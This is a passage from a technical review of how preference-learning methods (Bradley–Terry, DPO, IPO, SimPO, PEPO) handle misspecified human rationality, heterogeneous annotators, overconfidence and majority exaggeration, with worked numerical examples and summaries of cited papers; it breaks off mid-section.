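Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied a learner that can't rescale rewards. In their simulations, a person crosses a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. Each colour has its own reward, and the squares of the four rewards always add up to 1. This fixes the overall scale of the rewards, so the learner has to infer only their relative values. With the scale fixed, the person's choices carry information about b, and a wrong b can distort the inferred reward.

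Suppose a person cares about only one of two features, colour or distance. A beats B by 1 on colour and ties with it on distance. Offered this pair ten times, the person picks A eight times, which fits a b of 1.39. A learner that starts from even odds and assumes b is 1.39 ends with odds of about 7 to 1 for colour. If it assumes b is 0.5, the odds are still about 3 to 1 for colour. But if it assumes b is 5, a person who cares about colour would pick B less than 1% of the time. Picking B twice is then so unlikely if colour is what matters that the odds become 23 to 1 for distance, even though someone who cared only about distance would pick A and B equally often.

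Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating b is worse than underestimating it. One is that a higher b makes the learner more certain after a single choice. Another is that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed b rises. If a mistaken choice earns 1 unit less reward than the best choice, its probability is at most exp(−b) times that of the best choice. That factor is 0.61 for b = 0.5 and 0.007 for b = 5.

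The remaining proposition, that a low b is safe with a person who never errs, doesn't hold for every set of questions. It depends on the true reward being among the best-fitting rewards whatever b the learner assumes. Suppose the person values only red tiles, at 1 each, and picks a path with one more red tile and one more blue tile than its rival. Under the true reward, the chosen path is worth 1 more than its rival. Under a reward of about 0.71 for each colour, it is worth about 1.41 more, which makes the choice more probable at any b above zero. The proposition is more plausible when the questions cover the colours evenly, because errors of this kind then tend to cancel.

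The simulations show the asymmetry. When people were very noisy, a learner that first estimated b from 20 answers about known rewards did much better than one that assumed b = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. When b = 1 was too low, the inferred rewards were less accurate, but the behaviour they led to was about as good. Ghosal and colleagues say this is because quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

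They also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, extremal people cared about the most intense moment rather than the total, and optimistic people overrated their chances of a good outcome. Fitting b to demonstrations helped with the first two biases. For someone both myopic and extremal, it cut the error from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random. A learner with an exact model of both biases had an error of 0.05.

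Fitting b makes the learner trust the demonstrations less, which seems to account for much of the gain, but it doesn't reveal that a person is short-sighted. When the researchers lowered the default b from 1 to 0.5 for short-sighted people, most of the advantage of fitting disappeared, and when they raised it to 5, the advantage grew.

With optimistic people, fitting b made almost no difference. The best-fitting b varied a lot between reward functions, so an estimate from known rewards didn't carry over to unknown ones. At extreme optimism, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally badly.

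Seven real people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps each path spent on each colour. Fitting b improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but had no clear effect on those learned from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because it could avoid the unreliable kind.

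Seven people is a very small sample. Annotators also don't see a tally of each chatbot reply's merits, so their comparisons may resemble the hard demonstrations more than the easy comparisons.

### Errors that leave the ranking intact

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) asks which errors are harmless in principle. The learner has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state, and it looks for a reward that would produce this behaviour under its model. An error is harmless by the weaker of two standards if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and by the stronger if it ranks all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters because training rarely reaches the optimum.

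The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard whenever the person takes the best actions more often than any others and every action at least occasionally. The shape of the curve doesn't matter, so Thurstone's normal noise would do no harm. A bias would do harm if it made people usually pick a worse option, as with the pairs of gambles in which most people chose the inferior one.

Skalse and Abate prove that, by the stronger standard, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature or, in the maximum-entropy model, a wrong entropy weight. For a learner that assumes people always act optimally, no error is harmless, even by the weaker standard.

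However, the temperature must be the same in every state. In the earlier example of a careful and a rushed prompt, the true gap was 1 on both, but a learner that assumes b = 1 infers gaps of 2.2 and 0.41. The better reply still comes first on each prompt, so the best policy is unchanged, but the learner can misrank other policies. A policy that gives the better reply 70% of the time on both prompts earns more true reward than one that gives it 90% of the time on the careful prompt and 40% on the rushed one (1.4 against 1.3 over the two prompts), but less inferred reward (1.8 against 2.1).

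### Slight errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced these yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. A wrong temperature is harmless by this measure too, but several other errors, however slight, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more.

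One of them is an error in the discount factor. Suppose a robot can go straight to its goal or detour through another room. A new reward function adds 990 to the old one for entering the room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990 and the two changes cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.99 can't tell the new reward from the old one. If the true factor is 0.98, the loss counts as 980, and the detour is worth 10 more under the new reward than under the old. Scaling up both changes would make this difference arbitrarily large.

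An error about how actions work can have the same effect. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to go right might move straight, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, so behaviour on this floor can't distinguish the two rewards. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first reward encourages going right and the second punishes it.

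Skalse and Abate also prove that, in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, small errors in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. If A is worth 10.001 and B is worth 10, someone with b = 1 picks A 50.025% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, the figure is 49.975%, so a tiny change in behaviour reverses the ranking. Getting the ranking wrong matters little when the rewards are this close, but someone who strongly prefers one option and chooses very carelessly would produce the same figures.

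The results about discounting and slippery floors don't apply directly to DPO with single replies, because there is only one step and nothing to discount. They matter more for CPL, where the regret of a clip depends on the discount factor and how the environment works.

### A more hopeful analysis

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case. For any recording of actions drawn from a continuous range, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes in every state, but whose recorded actions lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. This person overvalues a very narrow range of actions around each recorded one. In the paper's example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the only recorded action is 1, so the learner concludes that the person likes high numbers.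 The person actually likes low numbers, but greatly overvalues numbers very close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, which seems right.

They then prove a more useful result for reward parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\,\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}\right)\right]$$

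The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameters. The right side is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour π* and the behaviour the learner assumes, averaged over the states the person visits. If a better model of the person reduces this divergence, the upper bound on the error falls in proportion.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, an action that loses appeal as a parameter rises must not regain it as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Most simple behaviour meets this condition, but Hong and colleagues describe a small maze that violates it, where going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

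The bound is loose when people's choices are noisy. For a single Bradley–Terry comparison with an unknown reward gap, c is at most b²/4, so 2/c is at least 8 for b = 1 and at least 800 for b = 0.1. The bound is also loose for discounting errors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the paper's formula limits the divergence to 400, which rules out almost nothing.

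The experiments are more encouraging than those figures. In small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when the model of the person was slightly wrong, the inferred reward was also only slightly wrong. One test used recordings of ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and blended it with a near-optimal policy to get a series of increasingly accurate models. The error in the reward fell as the imitation policy's share of the blend grew. But increasing that share moves the model directly towards the correct one, which may not happen when a researcher replaces one theory of human error with another.

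The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they let the learner consider different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes the pairs of indistinguishable rewards in the detour and slippery-floor examples. Hong and colleagues also average over the data that a person is likely to produce, whereas Skalse and Abate count a model as unsafe if it fails for even one reward.

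They also measure error differently. If people have b = 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which Hong and colleagues count as an error but Skalse and Abate do not. Swapping rewards of 10.001 and 10 is a negligible change by Hong and colleagues' measure but a complete reversal by Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate criticise plain distance between rewards for this reason, and their measure is the better guide to how a policy trained on the inferred rewards will behave.

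Skalse and Abate's worst cases require a learner that could infer a reward function with a bonus of 990 followed by a penalty of 1,000. A learner that favours small, simple rewards probably wouldn't infer one like that. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them. It is hard to know how much a large neural network restricts the rewards it can learn.

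### Knowing the kind of mistake

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight departures from rational planning, including random noise, optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. It scored a learner by the probability the learner gave to the true reward after watching a person act. A learner that treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational did far worse than one with the correct model, and sometimes worse than one that ignored the behaviour. The gap between the Boltzmann-rational model and the correct one was much larger than the gaps between biases when the learner modelled each bias correctly.

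When a person was short-sighted, a learner that modeled this often did better than the Boltzmann learner, even if it assumed the wrong degree of short-sightedness. The same was true if it assumed the person planned only a limited number of steps ahead when they actually discounted later rewards steeply.

Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. In a simulated merging task, a driver had one of four rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner could do no better than guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. From this behaviour, the learner gained about as much information as it would from ruling out two of the four rewards, but only because it correctly modelled the driver as short-sighted.

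Noise can help for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which one they prefer, but not by how much. Chan and colleagues prove that in some settings Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies the reward completely, while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

All of these people were simulated, and the Boltzmann learner assumed a fixed b of 10. A lower value might have reduced the error, given what Ghosal and colleagues found about overestimating b. But lowering b can only make the learner draw weaker conclusions from each choice, whereas a correct model of the bias lets it use the mistakes as evidence.

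### One reward for many people

The data used to train a chatbot come from many people. Differences in their rewards, like differences in their precision, can make the pooled choices violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each person's choices fit it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three replies and two groups of equal size, where everyone has b = 1.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
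|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the other group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the pooled data, A beats C 57.5% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time. If a single set of rewards produced these figures, A would beat B 55.5% of the time, but it does so 49.8% of the time.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, DPO's implicit rewards rank replies by their Borda count, which is their win rate against randomly drawn rivals. IPO uses the same win rate in place of a reward. The ranking therefore depends on which rivals the developer samples. If C makes up 2% of the sampled replies, and A and B share the rest equally, DPO ranks B first. At 4%, it ranks A first. B has the higher average reward in both cases, so the second ranking is wrong, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct it.

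The temperature can now also change the ranking. If the developer samples all three replies equally often, DPO ranks A first when everyone has b = 1 and B first when everyone has b = 0.5. At low precision, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant gaps, so averaging people's choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their reward gaps. But the curve flattens at high precision, so someone who strongly prefers B counts for little more than someone who mildly prefers A.

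Comparisons from anonymous annotators aren't enough to determine the average reward. Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's for 68% of people, and B's is 6 higher than A's for the other 32%. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.56 higher. A would also win 60% if its reward were 0.41 higher for everyone.

In another example from the same work, one group loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium, but DPO ranks medium first. The reversal is slight, since medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. A single person with these average rewards and b = 1 would choose medium in only 42% of those comparisons.

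The pattern also appears in rewards estimated from a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was the second or third preference of each political group. Average reward was highest for the fourth, "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative in comparisons changed the Borda winner. The rewards were calculated by applying a formula to survey answers, so the example shows that the two rules can disagree when opinion is split in realistic proportions, but it doesn't establish what the respondents would want from a chatbot.

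Average reward is problematic because it treats one person's unit of reward as equal to another's, and an annotator who is only more careful appears to have stronger preferences.

If we accept the average as the goal, it is possible to ask how far a method can fall short of it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They assume that each user follows Bradley–Terry with the same b, and they obtain these results for large b:

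| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | About b/2, the lowest any method can guarantee |
| RLHF and DPO, no limit on leaving the reference model | At least about b |
| RLHF and DPO, with such a limit | Exponential in b, or unbounded, depending on how the developer samples pairs |

Nash learning trains a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. This guarantee holds however the pairs are sampled and for any permitted distance from the reference model.

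Distortion grows as people choose more precisely. Suppose 60% of users get a utility of 0.1 from A and nothing from B, and 40% get 1 from B and nothing from A. With b = 5, the first group is so hesitant that A wins only 38% of comparisons. With b = 50, both groups almost always choose the option they prefer, and A wins 60%. A method that follows the majority then picks A, which gives an average utility of 0.06, while B would give 0.4, nearly seven times as much. The distortion bounds describe worst cases, and typical populations may fare much better.

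A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can find the policy with the best average reward, given enough data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* constructs a loss that does this by training the policy directly, as DPO does. The loss requires a label from every group on every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. These pairs are enough because, among them, the odds of A over B are the product of the groups' individual odds, so the log-odds equal the sum of the groups' reward gaps.

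The same work proves that no direct loss with this guarantee can use the pairs on which groups disagree. Using them would require training a separate reward model for each group, which would take far more resources. Two groups that each split evenly agree on half of all pairs, but ten such groups all agree on only about one pair in 500.

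## Why do preference objectives become overconfident?

Many of these results assume unlimited comparisons, but real preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair of replies. With one label, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best fit. Suppose an annotator sees replies A and B once and picks A. A reward gap of 1 gives that choice a probability of 73%, a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Every increase in the gap improves the fit, as it does for any pair that always receives the same label.

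Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how this affects DPO. The implicit reward gap is β times the difference between two log-ratios, so an infinite gap requires an infinite difference, however large β is. The loss therefore keeps falling until the rejected reply has a probability of zero. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but here it doesn't change the policy that training approaches.

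Any disagreement between labels makes the best-fitting gap finite. If annotators pick A 9 times out of 10, that gap is ln 9, as in the earlier example where β = 0.1 gave policy odds of 3.5 billion to 1. DPO would fit the same policy if they picked A 90 times out of 100, because it uses the best estimate of the share of people who prefer A and ignores the uncertainty around it. A rough 95% interval for that share runs from 53% to 99% after ten labels, and from 82% to 95% after a hundred. If the true share were 53%, the policy's odds should be less than 4 to 1.

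A single label can also favour the less popular reply. If 80% of people prefer A, one annotator in five picks B, and DPO then pushes the probability of A towards zero. Collecting three labels helps only partly, because all three agree 52% of the time and the preference then looks unanimous.

Training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. The push on the gap weakens as the fit improves, so if training moved the gap directly, reaching 10 would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. This slowdown gives little protection, because with β = 0.1 a gap of 5 already means odds of more than 10²¹ to 1. The network is better protected because it usually can't set each gap separately. A label on one pair also changes the probabilities for similar pairs, where other annotators may have chosen differently. The risk of overconfidence is greatest when the network is flexible enough to memorise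 individual labels and trains on them many times.

Ordinary RLHF has the same flaw in principle, because its reward model fits the same curve. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels. If the reward model stops at a reward gap of 3, the policy's odds are 20 to 1 with β = 1 and 2.7 to 1 with β = 3, so the KL penalty has an effect again. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

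### Giving the gap a finite target

IPO avoids infinite gaps by replacing the reward with a win rate against a random rival, which can't exceed 1. Suppose A always beats B and each is the rival half the time. A's win rate is 75%, counting a meeting with itself as a tie, and B's is 25%. The best policy's log-ratios must then differ by 0.5/β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn this into a loss for each labelled pair,

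$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. The loss rises again if h overshoots the target, and a larger β brings the target closer to zero.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compared DPO and IPO on three options. Each pair was labelled once, and the labels gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the top-ranked option at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large.

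Label smoothing keeps DPO's logistic curve but treats each label as slightly doubtful. With a smoothing rate ε, the loss for a pair with an implicit reward gap u is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

For a single label, this loss is lowest at u = ln((1 − ε)/ε), so with ε = 0.1, one click for A counts as a 90% preference for A. The table gives the policy's odds of A over B under each method, with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities.

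| Labels for A | DPO | DPO with 10% smoothing | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | Infinite | 3.5 billion to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3.8 million to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 90 of 100 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3.8 million to 1 | 55 to 1 |

Smoothing would need a rate of 38% to match IPO on the single label. Neither method distinguishes 9 of 10 labels favoring a response from 90 of 100, because both respond only to the share.

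Smoothing differs from assuming that annotators sometimes click at random, as Christiano and colleagues did for robot clips. Their assumption caps the predicted preference at 95%, but a larger gap still brings the prediction closer to that cap, so the best gap for a single label remains infinite. Smoothing also doesn't correct for known labelling errors. If annotators hit the wrong button 10% of the time and A gets 82% of the clicks, the true preference for A is 90%. A correction would therefore move the estimate away from 50%, whereas smoothing moves it closer.

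IPO's fixed target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is added to the reference model's existing preference. If the reference model gives the rejected reply 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one and β is 0.1, a policy that fits the IPO loss perfectly still gives the preferred reply only 13% of their combined probability.

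### More than one best policy

Comparisons can also leave a reward gap undetermined in DPO, as in the earlier CPL example where people had compared only two of three actions. Suppose annotators compare two replies that recommend blotting the carpet, and separately compare two that recommend bleach. They split evenly on each pair, and nobody compares blotting with bleach. If the reference model gives all four replies equal probability, a policy minimizes DPO's loss whenever it gives the two blotting replies the same probability as each other, and likewise the two bleach replies. A policy that recommends bleach 1% of the time therefore fits the data as well as one that recommends it 99% of the time.

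*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the known fact that the Bradley–Terry likelihood doesn't always have a single maximum. A finite and unique best fit exists only if, however we divide the replies into two groups, each group contains a reply that has beaten one from the other. The blotting and bleach replies fail this test because no comparison links them, and the pair with one label fails it because B has never beaten A.

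Only one of the policies that minimise DPO's loss has implicit rewards that match the true rewards up to a constant for each prompt, and training may find a different one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO doesn't remove this ambiguity.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues propose a different preference model that always has a unique best fit. Their training loss based on this model beat DPO on public benchmarks. But comparisons between blotting replies can't show what people think of bleach, so the unique fit must depend partly on the model's other assumptions.

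### Distrusting thin evidence

A learner could instead be cautious where it has little data. The PEPO algorithm in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) does this. Over-optimisation means that the training loss keeps improving while the model's answers stop improving or get worse.

PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small DPO-style model on each. It then scores a reply by the lowest probability any model gives it, after an adjustment that puts the models on a common scale. If three models give a reply 40%, 50% and 1%, its score is based on the 1%. A reply that looks good because of a few lucky labels is unlikely to get a high probability from every model.

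Each model also uses a shifted logistic curve, so a smaller reward gap gives the same predicted preference. In the theory, the shift depends on how many labels a pair has. If one model's subset contains 9 clicks out of 10 for A, the shift for those clicks is 1.1, and for 90 out of 100 it is 0.18. For 1 out of 1 it is infinite, which removes the push entirely. The theoretical version of PEPO therefore treats pairs with few labels differently from pairs with many, which DPO, IPO and smoothing do not, although in practice Barla and colleagues treat the shift as a setting to tune.

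With enough data, PEPO provably does nearly as well as any policy whose usual replies appear often enough in the dataset. The known guarantees for DPO require the data to cover the replies of every possible policy, including bad ones. However, the PEPO proof treats every prompt and reply as a separate entry in a table, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible replies. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so the bound is not useful for a language model.

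The experiments are more relevant to language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off with two or three subsets. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't select the best model. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76% with a Llama model and 87% with Mistral-7B. The better of two rival methods designed to prevent over-optimisation peaked at 71% and 83%.

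### Does an entropy bonus protect?

An entropy bonus rewards randomness, so it might help prevent extreme probabilities. We can test this with Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which trains on comparisons without a reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO from the objective of maximising reward plus α times the policy's entropy. The steps are the same as for DPO, but without a reference model the loss depends only on α times the difference in log-probabilities.

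SimPO adds two things that don't follow from the derivation. It divides each log-probability by the reply's length |y|, and it subtracts a fixed margin m from the gap:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - m\right)$$

With only one label, the optimal gap is still infinite for any α, so the entropy bonus protects against overconfidence no better than the KL penalty does in DPO. The margin strengthens the push toward a larger gap. For example, when the gap is 1, adding a margin of 1 raises the strength of that push from 0.27 to 0.5.

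Çağatan and Akgün then trained models online, where the model generates new replies during training and a reward model scores them. The scores are finite, so the best policy is finite too, but the policy can still exploit errors in the reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The bonus was the entropy term divided by the reply's length, and they used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries.

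At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models over-optimised at every entropy weight, whereas RLHF with a KL penalty was stable. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point with any of six entropy weights, even when the researchers halved the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁸. The largest model was stable at 10⁻⁷.

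The entropy and KL terms respond differently when a policy drifts into unlikely text. Suppose the reference model gives one word 99.9% of the probability and divides the rest among 999 others. A policy that picks evenly among all 1,000 words would get a bonus of 6.9α from an entropy term, but a penalty of 6.9β from a KL term. In the experiments, the entropy term rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the stable ones. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that training penalised randomness, the smallest model became stable at 10⁻⁶, but no setting worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

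Each setting had only one run, on a single task, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be chance. The failure at the higher learning rate is more convincing because it occurred at all three sizes. It also shows that over-optimisation can happen without overconfidence, since the failing models were becoming more random.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfident" can describe three different things about a preference-trained model:

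- **Its preference predictions.** The implicit rewards might predict that 99% of people prefer A when only 63% do.
- **Its policy's probabilities.** The model might give an answer a 99% probability when answers with that probability are right 70% of the time.
- **The wording a user reads.** The model might write "I'm certain" or state a guess without any hedge.

Infinite reward gaps directly cause overconfident preference predictions. A small β can make the policy's probabilities extreme even when the preference predictions are accurate. Neither determines how confident the model's wording sounds. A model could assign a 99.9% probability to the response "I'm not sure, but try cold water", and annotators who like a confident tone could teach a model to sound certain even if every reward gap were modest.

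A policy's probability also measures confidence only when a question has one right answer. A reply to the carpet question might have a low probability because there are many good ways to word it.

### Calibration before and after training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the policy's probabilities on 22,267 factual questions, taking the typical probability of each token in an answer as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect. This error rose from the base model to the post-trained model in all five pairs tested, for example from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% rose between 10-fold and 35-fold.

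Those figures should be read with caution. Huang and colleagues report in their main results that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 46% after post-training, but their breakdown by dataset implies that it rose from about 39% to 51%. They also conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the overconfidence, but in a separate test of three models, removing the chat format from the prompts eliminated 49% to 85% of the extra confident errors. Post-training may still be responsible for those errors, since that is when the models learned to respond to the chat format.

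The pairs combine several kinds of training, so they can't isolate the effect of preferences. A better test follows one model, Tülu 3, through successive training stages. Its developers trained it to imitate good answers, then applied DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. "Confident" again means at least 95% confidence.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy when confident |
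|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% |
| Imitation | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% |

Confident errors rose almost 14-fold from the first stage to the last, but confident correct answers also rose nearly fourfold, so accuracy among confident answers worsened less than the rise in errors alone suggests. This accuracy should be at least 95%, but it had already dropped below that before DPO lowered it further.

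Huang and colleagues also tested whether unlimited reward gaps cause overconfidence. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the same preference data, and its calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last. With a modified loss that stops widening the gap once it reaches a cap, the error ended at 0.363 and accuracy held steady, whereas accuracy fell by almost five points with DPO. About two-thirds of the increase in calibration error remained with the cap, so unlimited gaps on training pairs seem to be only part of the reason why a model becomes overconfident on unrelated factual questions.

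Other results are less consistent. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, using the same data for each method. They also measured the policy's probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

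| | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.163 | 81% |
| After DPO | 0.117 | 79% |
| After imitation | 0.034 | 88% |

DPO reduced the calibration error, but Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy rather than better-judged confidence. The model became slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't cleanly show the effect of a first round of preference training. Imitation also had an advantage, because it trained the model directly on correct answers and on judging its own answers.

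*TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that irrelevant additions to a prompt increased DPO's calibration error by 0.02, but it used confidence signals from verifiers and judges, which may differ from the policy's own probabilities. None of these studies tests whether implicit rewards predict the share of people who prefer a reply. Testing this would require new labels for pairs where the model predicts, say, a 99% preference.

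*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses DPO to bring a model's stated confidence into line with its token probabilities. This can make the two agree, but if the token probabilities are overconfident, the model will learn to overstate its confidence to users.

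## Does the wrong temperature make a model repeat the majority's answer?

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer gives that answer almost every time, even when a sizeable minority of the people in its training data preferred another.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how far preference training exaggerates a majority. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers reply A to reply B. The Bradley–Terry rewards that fit this share satisfy

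$$p = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

so exp(r_A) is proportional to p, and exp(r_B) to 1 − p. The best policy for RLHF or DPO multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), which is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β. Putting in the shares gives

$$\pi(A) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\, p^{1/\beta}, \qquad \pi(B) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)\, (1-p)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives both replies equal probability, the trained model's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. An 80–20 split has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about a million to 1 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model gives reply A.

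| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, but they expect the trained model to use one of them nearly all the time. For a 51–49 preference, that is right at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the model would still use the less popular word 40% of the time.

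The result extends to choices among more than two replies if people's choices obey Luce's axiom, with p now standing for the share of people who like a reply best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives these four answers equal probability, the trained model would recommend a higher minimum wage 81% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

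The exaggeration comes from the developer's choice of β and can occur even when people choose well. The derivation assumes that Bradley–Terry holds exactly and that training is perfect, with unlimited data. With an even reference, the exaggeration disappears at β = 1.

Slocum and colleagues describe the KL penalty as the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward and describes the KL penalty as counteracting it. The second description seems more accurate, because without any penalty the best policy would give reply A every time, even if only 51% of annotators preferred it. The penalty always reduces this tendency, but not by much at the usual settings.

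### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Developers can't simply set β to 1, because β also controls how closely the policy follows the reference model. If the reference model gives A 10% of the time, a policy trained with β = 1 gives A 31% of the time, even though 80% of annotators prefer A.

The two effects are tied together because KL divergence is a difference between two quantities. One is the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is minus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's replies. The other is the policy's own entropy H(π). Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each its own weight:

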